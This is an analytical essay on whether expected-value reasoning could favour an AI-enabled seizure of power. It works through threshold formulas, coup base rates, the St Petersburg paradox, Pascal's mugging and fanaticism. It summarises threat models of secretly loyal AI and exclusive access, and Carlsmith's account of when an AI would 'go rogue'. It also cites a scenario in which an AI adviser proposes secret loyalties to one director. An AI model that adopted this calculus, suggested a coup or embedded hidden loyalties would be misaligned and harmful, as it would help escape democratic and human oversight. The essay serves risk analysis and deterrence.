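# Expected-value reasoning about seizing power when the prize is control of the long-term future

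## What is the prize, and who could reach for it?

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group illegitimately takes control of a state, or of the world, with the help of advanced AI. Expected-value reasoning about such a seizure is a way to judge whether an attempt would be worth the risk to the person making it, given what they could win or lose and how likely each outcome is. The question arises because of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to do most human work and to reshape the economy and the balance of power. Many people think it might let a handful of people do what used to take thousands of willing helpers, and might make the prize far larger than anything a past usurper could hope for.

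Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens once AI systems can replace those people. They think the people most likely to attempt a seizure are leaders of AI companies and other AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. Project leaders direct the training of the systems and can demand access to versions that nobody else may use. Heads of state and senior officers can also demand access on grounds of national security. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces too, which gives them a respectable reason to insist that military AI obey them.

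Company leaders may also be unusually eager to build advanced AI. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain the technology, AI companies select leaders who believe in its upside, and those leaders will probably see enormous personal reward in continuing to build it even where that endangers everyone else. But this argument is about risky development, and a person can be eager to build dangerous technology without wanting to rule.

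An April 2025 report from Forethought describes three risk factors. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader and carry out orders that human staff would balk at. AI systems could be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research and hacking, which would make it hard for anyone else to stop them. These factors reinforce one another, since exclusive access makes secret loyalties easier to create and harder for outsiders to find. All three involve AI well beyond what existed when the report came out. Open and secret loyalties become most dangerous once governments and armies rely on AI, but exclusive access would be dangerous even before then.

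### Utility and expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver can pay $20 for a garage or park on the street for free, with a one-in-ten chance of a $150 fine. The street costs an average of 0.1 × $150 = $15, so it is the better choice in dollars.

Now suppose the driver has $100 in the bank and a fine would mean missing the rent. Dollars no longer measure how much the outcomes matter to the driver. Decision theorists therefore use utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. Say the driver assigns 0 to losing nothing, −20 to paying for the garage and −400 to getting the fine. Parking on the street then has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−400) = −40, which is worse than the garage's −20.

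The same calculation can also favour the gamble, because even a small chance of a prize that someone values enormously can outweigh a likely and painful failure. The minimum chance needed follows from the utilities of success, failure and not trying, so the result depends heavily on what "success" means.

### Three prizes

The prize could be control of a company's AI, which means deciding whom the systems obey and what they work on. It could be control of a state, with its taxes, courts and army. Or it could be lasting control of humanity's future, where one person or a small group makes all the decisions that matter for everyone. Such control would last because of lock-in, where whoever holds power can keep their choices in force for a very long time.

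People in the industry have described the prize in the grandest of these terms. In an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that if the company succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe." OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The light cone is all of the universe that life from Earth could in theory affect, as Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* explains. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general, quotes the remark and dates it to 2020, but its footnote links to a video from May 2019.

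Altman added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." Two months before the video, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled it. Altman was talking about who should own the proceeds of AGI, and he mentioned the prize to say that investors should not get all of it. The remark is good evidence of how large an insider thought the prize might be, but it is no evidence that he wanted to seize anything.

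OpenAI has since dropped the cap. In a May 2025 post quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), the company wrote that the cap had made sense when a single dominant AGI effort looked possible, but no longer did with many companies in the field. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that all equity holders now own ordinary stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before accepting the change. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the most important outcome is that directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. If OpenAI's later view of the market is right, no single company is on course to capture the light cone merely by succeeding at its business.

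The three prizes need separate calculations, because expected value multiplies the value of an outcome by the probability of that same outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive has a 50% chance of gaining unchecked control of the company's AI, then a 20% chance of turning that into control of a state, and then a 10% chance of turning control of the state into lasting control of the future. The chance of lasting control of the future is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Multiplying the value of the whole future by the 50% chance of controlling the company's AI would overstate the expected value fiftyfold.

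### How a company could lead to everything else

The real probabilities in that chain may be higher than the invented ones, and some routes to power bypass the state. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the economic route. Rose Hadshar wrote it and also co-wrote the Forethought report, so the two are not fully independent sources.

World output is about $110 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labour. No company today earns as much as 1% of the total. A developer with even a temporary monopoly on AI that could do most of that labour might take in trillions of dollars a year. If it then grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough, it would eventually produce nearly all of world output. For example, if one actor started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 5%,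 the ratio of its output to theirs would rise by about 24% a year. Within 22 years, it would produce more than 99% of the total.

Hadshar sets demanding conditions for this. The actor would have to start with more than half of world output and accept the losses from giving up trade. It would also have to keep its technology from spreading, which requires tight internal coordination. And its members would have to be unworried about the precedent, even though a faction with more than half of the winner's resources could later do the same to its partners.

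Another route is through space, where the first actor with advanced spacecraft might claim resources and hold them indefinitely, provided that latecomers cannot overtake the early probes and that stars are easier to defend than to attack. Hadshar is unsure about both conditions. Latecomers could spend the waiting time building faster probes, and even if a star is easier to defend than to attack, a solar system or a galaxy may not be.

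Seizing a state is a shorter route to control of the long-term future. Very rapid AI progress might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate all rivals. Whoever had seized that country would then hold that advantage too. Forethought names the United States as the country at the frontier in 2025 and China as a possible successor.

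80,000 Hours argues that such control would last because AI could remove the weaknesses that have made dictatorships vulnerable until now. Strikes and uprisings lose much of their power when machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems running a government could go on serving a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies, but the ruler of a single country could still be threatened by other countries, even with all its soldiers and workers automated.

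### Why the chain might break

The main difficulty is that no institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government, so, as 80,000 Hours puts it, a long path may remain between seizing one institution and controlling the future. Seizing even one institution may fail. AI may hit a ceiling in important abilities such as persuasion, or automating AI research may not speed up progress enough for any developer to pull far ahead. Voters, the media and most people who are now powerful stand to lose from a seizure and will resist if they can see it coming. A would-be ruler who doubts the AI's obedience also has reason to fear that it would turn on them next.

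The most developed objection to the idea that AI could make world control possible comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that advanced AI would not undo nuclear deterrence. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker that wanted to destroy a country's cities had to defeat its army first. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield, so greater wealth and numbers are no longer enough to conquer it. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a country that grew immensely rich through AI could not safely invade a poor nuclear-armed one.

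AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that reliably destroyed an enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence against that arsenal. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, while the other side added decoys and cut its control systems off from outside networks. A perfect defence would have to stop every means of delivery, including any the enemy invented in response. Fearon makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, which would create worse problems than nuclear weapons.

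A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. Anyone tempted to try would therefore have no trustworthy probability to use in an expected-value calculation.

The argument applies only to states facing other states. A nuclear arsenal protects a country from invaders, but not from its own president or a company inside its borders. A usurper who captured a nuclear-armed state would presumably inherit its deterrent, so if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would make that state easier to keep even though they make the world harder to take over.

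It is less clear whether deterrence also blocks the routes through wealth and space. Fearon holds that a nuclear-armed state can resist coercion on any issue it cares about enough, by raising the risk of nuclear war. A government about to lose all say over the resources beyond Earth might care enough. But it would have to notice in time and be willing to risk the destruction of its cities over something its citizens may regard as science fiction.

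The prize also doesn't have to be real for someone to try to seize it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the facts do. The same is presumably true of a chief executive who wrongly thinks they could take over the world.

### Guesses at the odds

Members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have guessed at the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator of the world. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and are higher if small groups count as well as individuals. These figures assume that AI systems themselves don't take over, so the overall probability is lower. For someone who thinks such a takeover is 30% likely, the range falls to between 1.4% and 14%.

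The tenfold spread in guesses within one team shows how little there is to go on. The guesses also combine the chance that some CEO tries to seize power with the chance that the attempt works, whereas someone deciding whether to try needs to know the chance of success separately. A figure of 10% could mean that an attempt is certain but has only a one-in-ten chance of working, or that an attempt is unlikely but would be sure to succeed.

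## When does the arithmetic favour an attempt?

Anyone deciding whether to seize power has to compare succeeding, failing and not trying. Let W, F and S stand for the utilities the person assigns to these, in that order, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pW + (1 − p)F. That is better than not trying when

pW + (1 − p)F > S

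The left side equals F + p(W − F), and subtracting F from both sides gives p(W − F) > S − F. The person prefers success to failure, so W − F is positive, and dividing by it gives

p > (S − F) / (W − F)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, the chance of success above which an attempt has a higher expected value than not trying. The numerator is what the person would lose by trying and failing, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and failure.

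Suppose someone puts failure at 0 and not trying at 100. The threshold then depends only on how much they value sole control:

| Utility of sole control (W) | Calculation | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 / 300 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 / 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

If W is lower than S, the threshold is above 100%, so no chance of success is high enough. Many people are presumably in this position, because they would hate to rule the world.

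The bottom row describes someone with very strange preferences. Utility has no natural unit, so decision theorists measure it by the gambles someone would accept. Someone who sets W at 1,000,000 would give up a life worth 100 for any chance of sole control better than 1 in 10,000, with ruin otherwise. Anyone who uses such a number should recognise that it commits them to accepting that gamble. Whether it makes sense to value any prize that highly, or without limit, is a separate question.

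### What the person has to lose

S is the value of the future the person expects if they make no attempt, which may be much better than their life today. The chief executive of a leading AI company is already rich, has influence with governments and may expect to become far richer as the technology improves. If that expectation raises S from 100 to 200 while W stays at 300, the threshold rises from 33% to 67%. If the board is about to dismiss the executive and S drops to 20, the threshold falls to 7%.

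S also includes everything the person could achieve by lawful means, such as growing the company, lobbying or running for office. An attempt should be compared with the best of these options, so someone who can get most of what they want lawfully has little reason to risk an attempt.

Failure could mean death, prison or only disgrace. With S at 100 and W at 300, a disgraced executive who keeps a fortune and values failure at 50 has a threshold of 20%. One who expects to die in prison, and values that at −200, has a threshold of 60%. For someone who values W at 1,000,000, the same punishment raises the threshold only from 0.01% to 0.03%, and failure would have to be as bad as −10,000 to raise it to 1%. Punishment therefore deters people with moderate ambitions much better than people with enormous ones.

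AI could also reduce how much someone loses if an attempt fails. If the attempt consisted of giving AI systems a secret loyalty, and that loyalty could pass for a training fault if discovered, the culprit might lose very little. Someone who values such a failure at 90 needs less than a 5% chance of success for the arithmetic to favour an attempt, even if W is only 300.

### Success in stages

For the largest prize, p is the chance of succeeding at every stage on the way to it. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of seizing the country with the most advanced AI, then a 50% chance of holding it, then a 50% chance of extending control to the rest of the world. The chance of succeeding at all three stages is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If F is 0 and S is 100, W must be above 1,333 to justify the attempt.

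The AI also has to keep obeying, which a coup leader would find hard to ensure because most of the people who could help supervise it would oppose the coup. If the chance of lasting obedience is 80%, the overall chance falls to 6%. Even 80% may be too high for control meant to last a very long time, since a 1% risk each year of losing control of the AI leaves only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century.

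A 30% chance of seizing a country is lower than the historical record might suggest. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%. But plotters tend to wait until they have some assurance of success, as Qi (2024) points out in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. Nearly all of those plotters also had the support of soldiers, which an AI company's chief executive would not have.

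How someone takes power affects how long they keep it, so the percentage for each stage has to assume that the earlier stages went as planned. According to *Replication data for The Rise Predicts the Fall*, which covers changes of leader in nondemocratic states, those who overthrow a whole regime with a strong and loyal coalition are much less likely to lose power by force than those who take over through normal succession or a reshuffle among the elite. Their victory shows potential rivals how strong they are. A quick palace coup with a 50% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of lasting has a 15% chance overall. A slower one with a 30% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of lasting has a 21% chance, so the riskier start may be the better plan. An army of obedient machines might frighten rivals as much as a coalition does, but nobody has any data on that.

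Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also make an attempt look worse than it is, because partial success may be worth a lot. Suppose W is 1,000. A 7.5% chance of that is worth 75, which is less than the 100 from not trying. But there is also a 7.5% chance of holding the country without extending control beyond it. If the person values ruling one country at 500, that adds 37.5 and brings the attempt's expected value to 112.5, which is more than 100. A serious calculation would list each place where the plan could stop, instead of simplifying to one kind of success and one kind of failure.

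### Why a bigger prize may change little

A larger future may be worth more even to someone who never attempts a seizure, so a prize as large as the whole future doesn't necessarily push the threshold close to zero. Suppose a chief executive expects to end up lawfully owning 1% of everything, while a successful seizure would bring all of it and a failed attempt would leave nothing. If utility is proportional to resources, which is doubtful, the threshold is a 1% chance of success. If the future contained a million times more resources, W and S would both be a million times larger, and the threshold would still be 1%.

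If failure is valued at 0, the threshold is S divided by W. A larger future therefore lowers the threshold only if S, the value of the person's lawful share of it, grows proportionally less than W.

Ordinary shares in a company keep up with growing AI wealth, at least until taxes, new investors or new laws reduce the owner's portion, but returns under OpenAI's old profit cap would not have kept up. A limit on lawful gains can therefore make a seizure more attractive by comparison, even if the limit has other merits and leaves people with less money to spend on seizing power. Heads of state and generals have an even weaker claim on AI wealth, because their salaries don't rise with it and their terms of office end. In this respect, they may have more to gain from a seizure than the owners of AI companies.

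Economists who study civil war have met the same problem. A richer country is a better prize for rebels, but its people also give up more income when they leave work to fight. In their research survey *Civil War* (2010), Blattman and Miguel cite James Fearon's point that the two effects can cancel out. If the state gets all its revenue by taxing its citizens' incomes, income may have no effect on the amount of fighting.

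The effects stop cancelling when wealth reaches the state without raising wages. Blattman and Miguel describe a model by Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó in which a boom in a capital-intensive industry raises the risk of conflict, because the state becomes more valuable to capture while wages don't rise, whereas a boom in a labour-intensive industry raises wages and lowers the risk. An economy run by AI could be an extreme case of the first kind, with a much richer state and no rise in most people's pay. Owners of AI companies would be an exception, since the boom would raise their income.

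It also matters whether a loss is permanent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, examined the common idea that poor countries have more civil wars because their people have little to lose. In their model, having little to lose can explain why wars break out after incomes fall, but not why poor countries fight more. A permanently poor country offers less to win as well as less to lose. If S falls from 100 to 50 and W from 300 to 150, the threshold stays at 33%. A bad year reduces only that year's income, and a winner would still enjoy all the later years. If it takes 20 from both S and W, the threshold falls to 80 / 280, or 29%.

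These models are about groups of fighters, and most of the evidence behind them comes from countries much poorer than the United States. They still support the general point that a prize has to be weighed against what people would give up to pursue it.

### A framework borrowed from AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for AI systems in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He asks when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to gain power in harmful ways that its developers never intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an agent can have some reason to want it and still have better reasons not to seize it. Carlsmith therefore thinks people are often too quick to conclude from the usefulness of power that an AI would try to seize it.

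He compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. Besides the chance of success, the comparison depends on how satisfied the agent is with the alternative (S), how much it wants the power (W), how much it dislikes the prospect of failure (F), and how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which he calls "inhibition".

Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Carlsmith doesn't assign utilities, so these are invented. Suppose she values getting caught at −50, her present life at 100 and a successful theft at 180. Her threshold for the chance of success is then 150 / 230, or 65%, so a 50% chance isn't enough. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 40, the threshold would be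 39% and stealing would have the higher expected value. If her aversion to lying and stealing also took 60 off the value of success, leaving it at 120, the threshold would rise to 53% and she would stay.

The framework's main example is a person, so most of it applies unchanged to a human usurper, who also has to consider the odds, the best alternative and the means. Just as the employee's payoff must account for life on the run, W should be the value of the world the usurper would really get, which might be half ruined by war and full of people who want the usurper dead.

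Carlsmith also requires the agent to care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. For people, this limits how much the distant future can add to W. A 60-year-old who cares only about personal comfort gains nothing from controlling other galaxies. The long-term future is a large prize only for someone who cares what happens after their death, or who expects AI to extend their life greatly.

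Other parts of the framework fit people less well. Carlsmith sets aside agents that want power for its own sake, because the usual argument about AI treats power as a means to other goals. Many people enjoy being in charge, and for them W may be high even if they have no plans for the world.

Developers can also try to shape both what an AI wants and what it is able to do. Carlsmith points out that societies do both with crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. A chief executive's values are already largely formed, so others can mainly change the executive's options, by making an attempt less likely to succeed, making failure worse or making the lawful alternative better.

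Carlsmith's discussion of very powerful AI is also relevant to people. Much of the older writing about AI takeover describes a system with a decisive strategic advantage, which could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Failure hardly affects the calculation because it almost never happens. With a 99% chance of success, F at 0 and S at 100, an attempt has the higher expected value as soon as W is above about 101. A person who commanded such a system and could rely on it would be in nearly the same position. A mild preference for being in charge would be enough to favour an attempt, even if they didn't place an astronomical value on the future.

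### Moral cost and refusal

A person's attitude to the means can enter the calculation as a cost. Let M be how much the person minds the lying, betrayal and violence involved, and assume they pay this cost whether or not the attempt works. An attempt then has the higher expected value when

p > (S + M − F) / (W − F)

With F at 0, S at 100 and W at 300, a moral cost of 50 raises the threshold from 33% to 50%. A cost of 250 raises it to 117%, which rules out an attempt. Carlsmith's basic framework counts the cost only when the attempt succeeds, although he mentions in a footnote that failure can involve the same wrongs. For a seizure of power, it seems better to count the cost whether or not the attempt succeeds, since someone who fails has usually already deceived many people.

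If M is fixed, a large enough prize will outweigh it. With W at 1,000,000 and M at 250, the threshold is only 0.035%. But M may grow with the prize, since taking away everyone else's say over the future is plausibly a greater wrong when there is more future to decide about. If M is always half of W, the threshold stays above 50% however large the prize becomes.

Some people would refuse to seize power whatever the prize. This differs from having a very high M, because they rule out the option before comparing any numbers, and raising W makes no difference. Nor is their refusal well described by treating participation in a coup as infinitely bad. Any chance of an infinitely bad outcome is itself infinitely bad in expectation, so they would have to turn down every job that made them even slightly more likely to take part in a coup one day. Someone who simply refuses to join coups can take the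 job and still refuse to join one.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that the safety of AI systems will depend heavily on motives of this kind, which reject an action itself instead of judging it by its long-term results. Such motives seem at least as important in a person with a chance at sole control, because someone restrained only by a calculation may change their mind whenever the estimates change.

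Someone who has never thought of an option can easily be mistaken for someone who has refused it. Carlsmith gives the example of a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob an elderly neighbour, but has never thought of it. A similar leader might behave well for years until someone suggested a coup, and an advanced AI could make that suggestion. Forethought imagines a project director who fears that defence officials will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees.

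A refusal can also be too narrow. Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI with many ways to take over could find one that its prohibitions don't cover. Similarly, a human leader who would never order soldiers to fire on a crowd might still postpone an election, and then postpone it again. Carlsmith thinks the problem may be manageable if the prohibitions are broad enough and include one against taking over at all. Such a broad refusal would also protect against a human leader, provided the leader could recognise the second postponement as part of a seizure.

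## Does a large enough prize justify any chance, however small?

If there is no limit to how much someone can value sole control, and S doesn't grow along with W, the threshold probability can get as close to zero as you like. A large enough prize would then justify an attempt with any chance of success, however small. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether to accept such gambles or conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

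### The St Petersburg game

The dispute goes back to a gambling puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value:

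1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payout grows without limit, so someone who cared only about expected dollars would pay any price to play once, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25, according to an older Stanford entry, also called *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998).

No real bank could pay the largest prizes. If the most a bank could pay was about $70 trillion, which is the prize for 46 tosses and roughly two-thirds of a year's world output, the game's expected value would be only $47. But if a player sees even a tiny chance that the bank can pay without limit, the expected value is infinite again, since any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

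Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic answer in 1738, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954). He proposed that an extra coin adds less utility the richer its owner is. Specifically, utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount. In his version of the game, with a first prize of one ducat, the chance to play is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

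Logarithmic utility also makes enormous prizes much less tempting. Suppose an executive has $1 billion and would have $1 after a failed attempt or $10³⁰ (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) after a successful one. If utility is the number of zeros, S is 9, F is 0 and W is 30, so the threshold is 30%. Squaring the prize to $10⁶⁰ only lowers the threshold to 15%.

Bernoulli went further and wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might gain. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so total ruin is infinitely bad and the threshold rises to 100%. He counted the ability to earn as part of a person's fortune, even a beggar's ability to beg, so disgrace would not ruin an executive in his sense, though being put to death presumably would. But people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to work, which wouldn't be sensible if death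 were infinitely bad.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that bigger prizes bring the puzzle back. If the prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 without end. The same method works against any utility function with no upper limit, because some prize is always large enough to supply the utility needed.

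Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes Menger's claim that obviously no normal person would risk a whole fortune on his game. The smallest prize in Menger's version is more than six times the player's fortune, so a player who staked everything would be sure to come out ahead. Peters also objects to averaging over imaginary parallel lives, because a person has only one life, and each loss in it leaves less to stake on the next bet. That is a good reason to avoid a long series of double-or-nothing bets, like those Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would accept.

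The argument from averaging over time is weaker against a single gamble. Varma (2013) points out in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox* that one random number could replace the series of coin tosses, leaving no sequence in time to average over. Varma also repairs Menger's proof by comparing the game with a guaranteed sum, and shows that someone with logarithmic utility would rather play, however large the sum. Menger's conclusion therefore seems to stand, and diminishing utility does not remove the problem if utility has no upper limit.

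### Pascal's mugging and the size of the future

Expected-value reasoning can go wrong even when the prize is finite. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values happy days without limit, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in extra days of life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will deliver, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more days.

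Estimates of how many people might live in the future can take the place of the mugger's promise. Nick Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue, estimated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that at least 10³⁵ human lives are physically possible, or 10⁵⁸ if people can exist as software. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) stresses that these figures are for how many people could live. An expected-value calculation needs the average number who will live, allowing for the chance that humanity never leaves Earth. Newberry's rough estimate of that average is 10³⁰, compared with about 100 billion people who have lived so far.

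Suppose a chief executive would die in a failed attempt to seize power, expects 10³⁰ future people, and values ruling each of them at one trillionth of the executive's own life. Sole control is then worth 10¹⁸ times as much as the executive's life, so expected value favors an attempt if its chance of success is above one in 10¹⁸, which is less likely than being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

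*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging that involves no magic, which makes it harder to dismiss. A stranger in a pub wants a free pint and argues for it from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. If that argument could justify buying the drink, a similar one could justify a hopeless coup.

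### The case for accepting the gamble

Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain good. Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* illustrates this with a choice between two charities. One will almost certainly save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The other hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, and admits that this is probably impossible. A fanatic gives to the second if the possible future contains enough value.

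Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this view has worse consequences than accepting it. It seems reasonable to accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly better prize, and most people would. Suppose someone starts with a sure good and keeps making such trades, each time reducing the chance by 1% of its current value. After about 1,375 trades, the chance is one in a million. If every trade was an improvement, the final tiny chance of a vast prize must be better than the original sure good.

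Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the trades with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one worth a hundred years that is slightly less reliable, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person predictably dies that night.

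Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has to do one of the following:

- It can be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure good for a minute chance of a big enough prize.
- It can be timid, and at some point allow someone to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It can reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

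Giving up transitivity lets the dying person approve of each exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But someone with such preferences could keep exchanging tickets, paying a small fee each time, until they had the original ticket back and less money. Most attempts to avoid recklessness therefore accept some timidity.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the problem is a reason to set formal decision theory aside. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he argues that people managed without the theory for most of history and can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. On this view, someone whose calculation recommends a coup with a one-in-a-billion chance of success may just have used the theory where it doesn't work. But Schwitzgebel doesn't say exactly how large a value must be for the theory to fail, so it is hard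 to know when to ignore it.

Wilkinson's argument also concerns moral value, or how good the world is as a whole. It is fairly natural to think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, but much less so to think that ruling twice as many people is twice as satisfying. Someone who wants power for selfish reasons could therefore agree with Wilkinson about morality and still have no reason to gamble. Whether the moral argument could apply to a seizure by someone with good intentions is a separate question.

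### A ceiling on utility

If utility is bounded, the prize has a maximum possible value, and the threshold can't fall below its level at that maximum. With F at 0, S at 100 and a maximum of 1,000, the threshold is at least 10%.

The table compares someone whose utility is proportional to resources with someone whose utility levels off towards 1,000. Both value what they have now at 100 and would lose all of it if they failed.

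| Prize, as a multiple of present resources | Threshold with proportional utility | Threshold with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

(The second person's utility is 1,000x / (x + 9), where x is the multiple of present resources.)

This person's decision would hardly change if the prize were a million times their present resources instead of a thousand times. But the ceiling has to be fairly low to make much difference, since a ceiling of 10,000 would still allow attempts with just over a 1% chance of success.

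Personal pleasure plausibly has a ceiling. In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that any sum above about 17 million ducats would give him no more pleasure than that amount, which reduced the value of the coin game to 13 ducats. The older Stanford entry casts doubt on this, because people who tire of one pleasure can turn to another, and the very rich always seem to find something new to want. Still, one person may be able to enjoy only so much in a lifetime.

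The standard axioms of expected utility also provide a technical argument for a ceiling on value. One of them, continuity, requires that if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An outcome C of infinite value would violate this, because any chance of getting it would be better than B. The axioms therefore require bounded utility once gambles like the St Petersburg game are allowed. Someone who finds unlimited value plausible can reply that this is a reason to reject continuity.

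A ceiling on value leads to timidity near the top. If a person's life is already worth 999 out of a possible 1,000, they should refuse a 0.2% risk of losing everything, no matter how much they might gain. This sounds sensible for a billionaire deciding about personal wealth, but worse for a government that declines a chance to save a trillion more lives because enough people are already doing well.

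A ceiling on the goodness of the whole world has a stranger drawback. The value of another happy life would depend on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and so on how many happy lives there have been. Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism may have to let events in ancient Egypt affect their choices about the future, even though they can't change those events.

### Ignoring very small chances

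Another way to avoid paying the mugger is to treat his promise as impossible. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever the prize. Otherwise, he says, they will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

The naturalist Buffon made a similar suggestion in 1777, with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. He chose that figure because mortality tables put a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day at about that level, and healthy men of that age don't worry about it. The newer Stanford entry points out that men like Buffon could ignore such a risk without being right to do so.

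Any fixed cut-off also makes tiny differences in probability matter too much. Under Buffon's cut-off, a plan with a 0.0101% chance of success could be worth attempting for a large enough prize, while a plan with a 0.0099% chance would be worth nothing. Wilkinson counts this sensitivity among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism.

It is also unclear which chances to round down. Each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of them has to occur. A coup with a 5% chance of success might succeed in any of a million slightly different ways, each with a 1 in 20 million chance. Someone who ignored each of these separately would conclude that the coup couldn't succeed. The sensible approach is to add up all the ways of succeeding before rounding, but the rule must then specify which outcomes to group together.

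A related problem is that the result can depend on when someone applies the cut-off. Suppose a seizure has four stages, each with a 5% chance of success. The overall chance is 1 in 160,000, so someone using Buffon's cut-off would dismiss the plan. But if the first three stages happened to succeed, perhaps through ordinary business decisions made for other reasons, the remaining chance would be 5% and the cut-off would no longer rule out an attempt.

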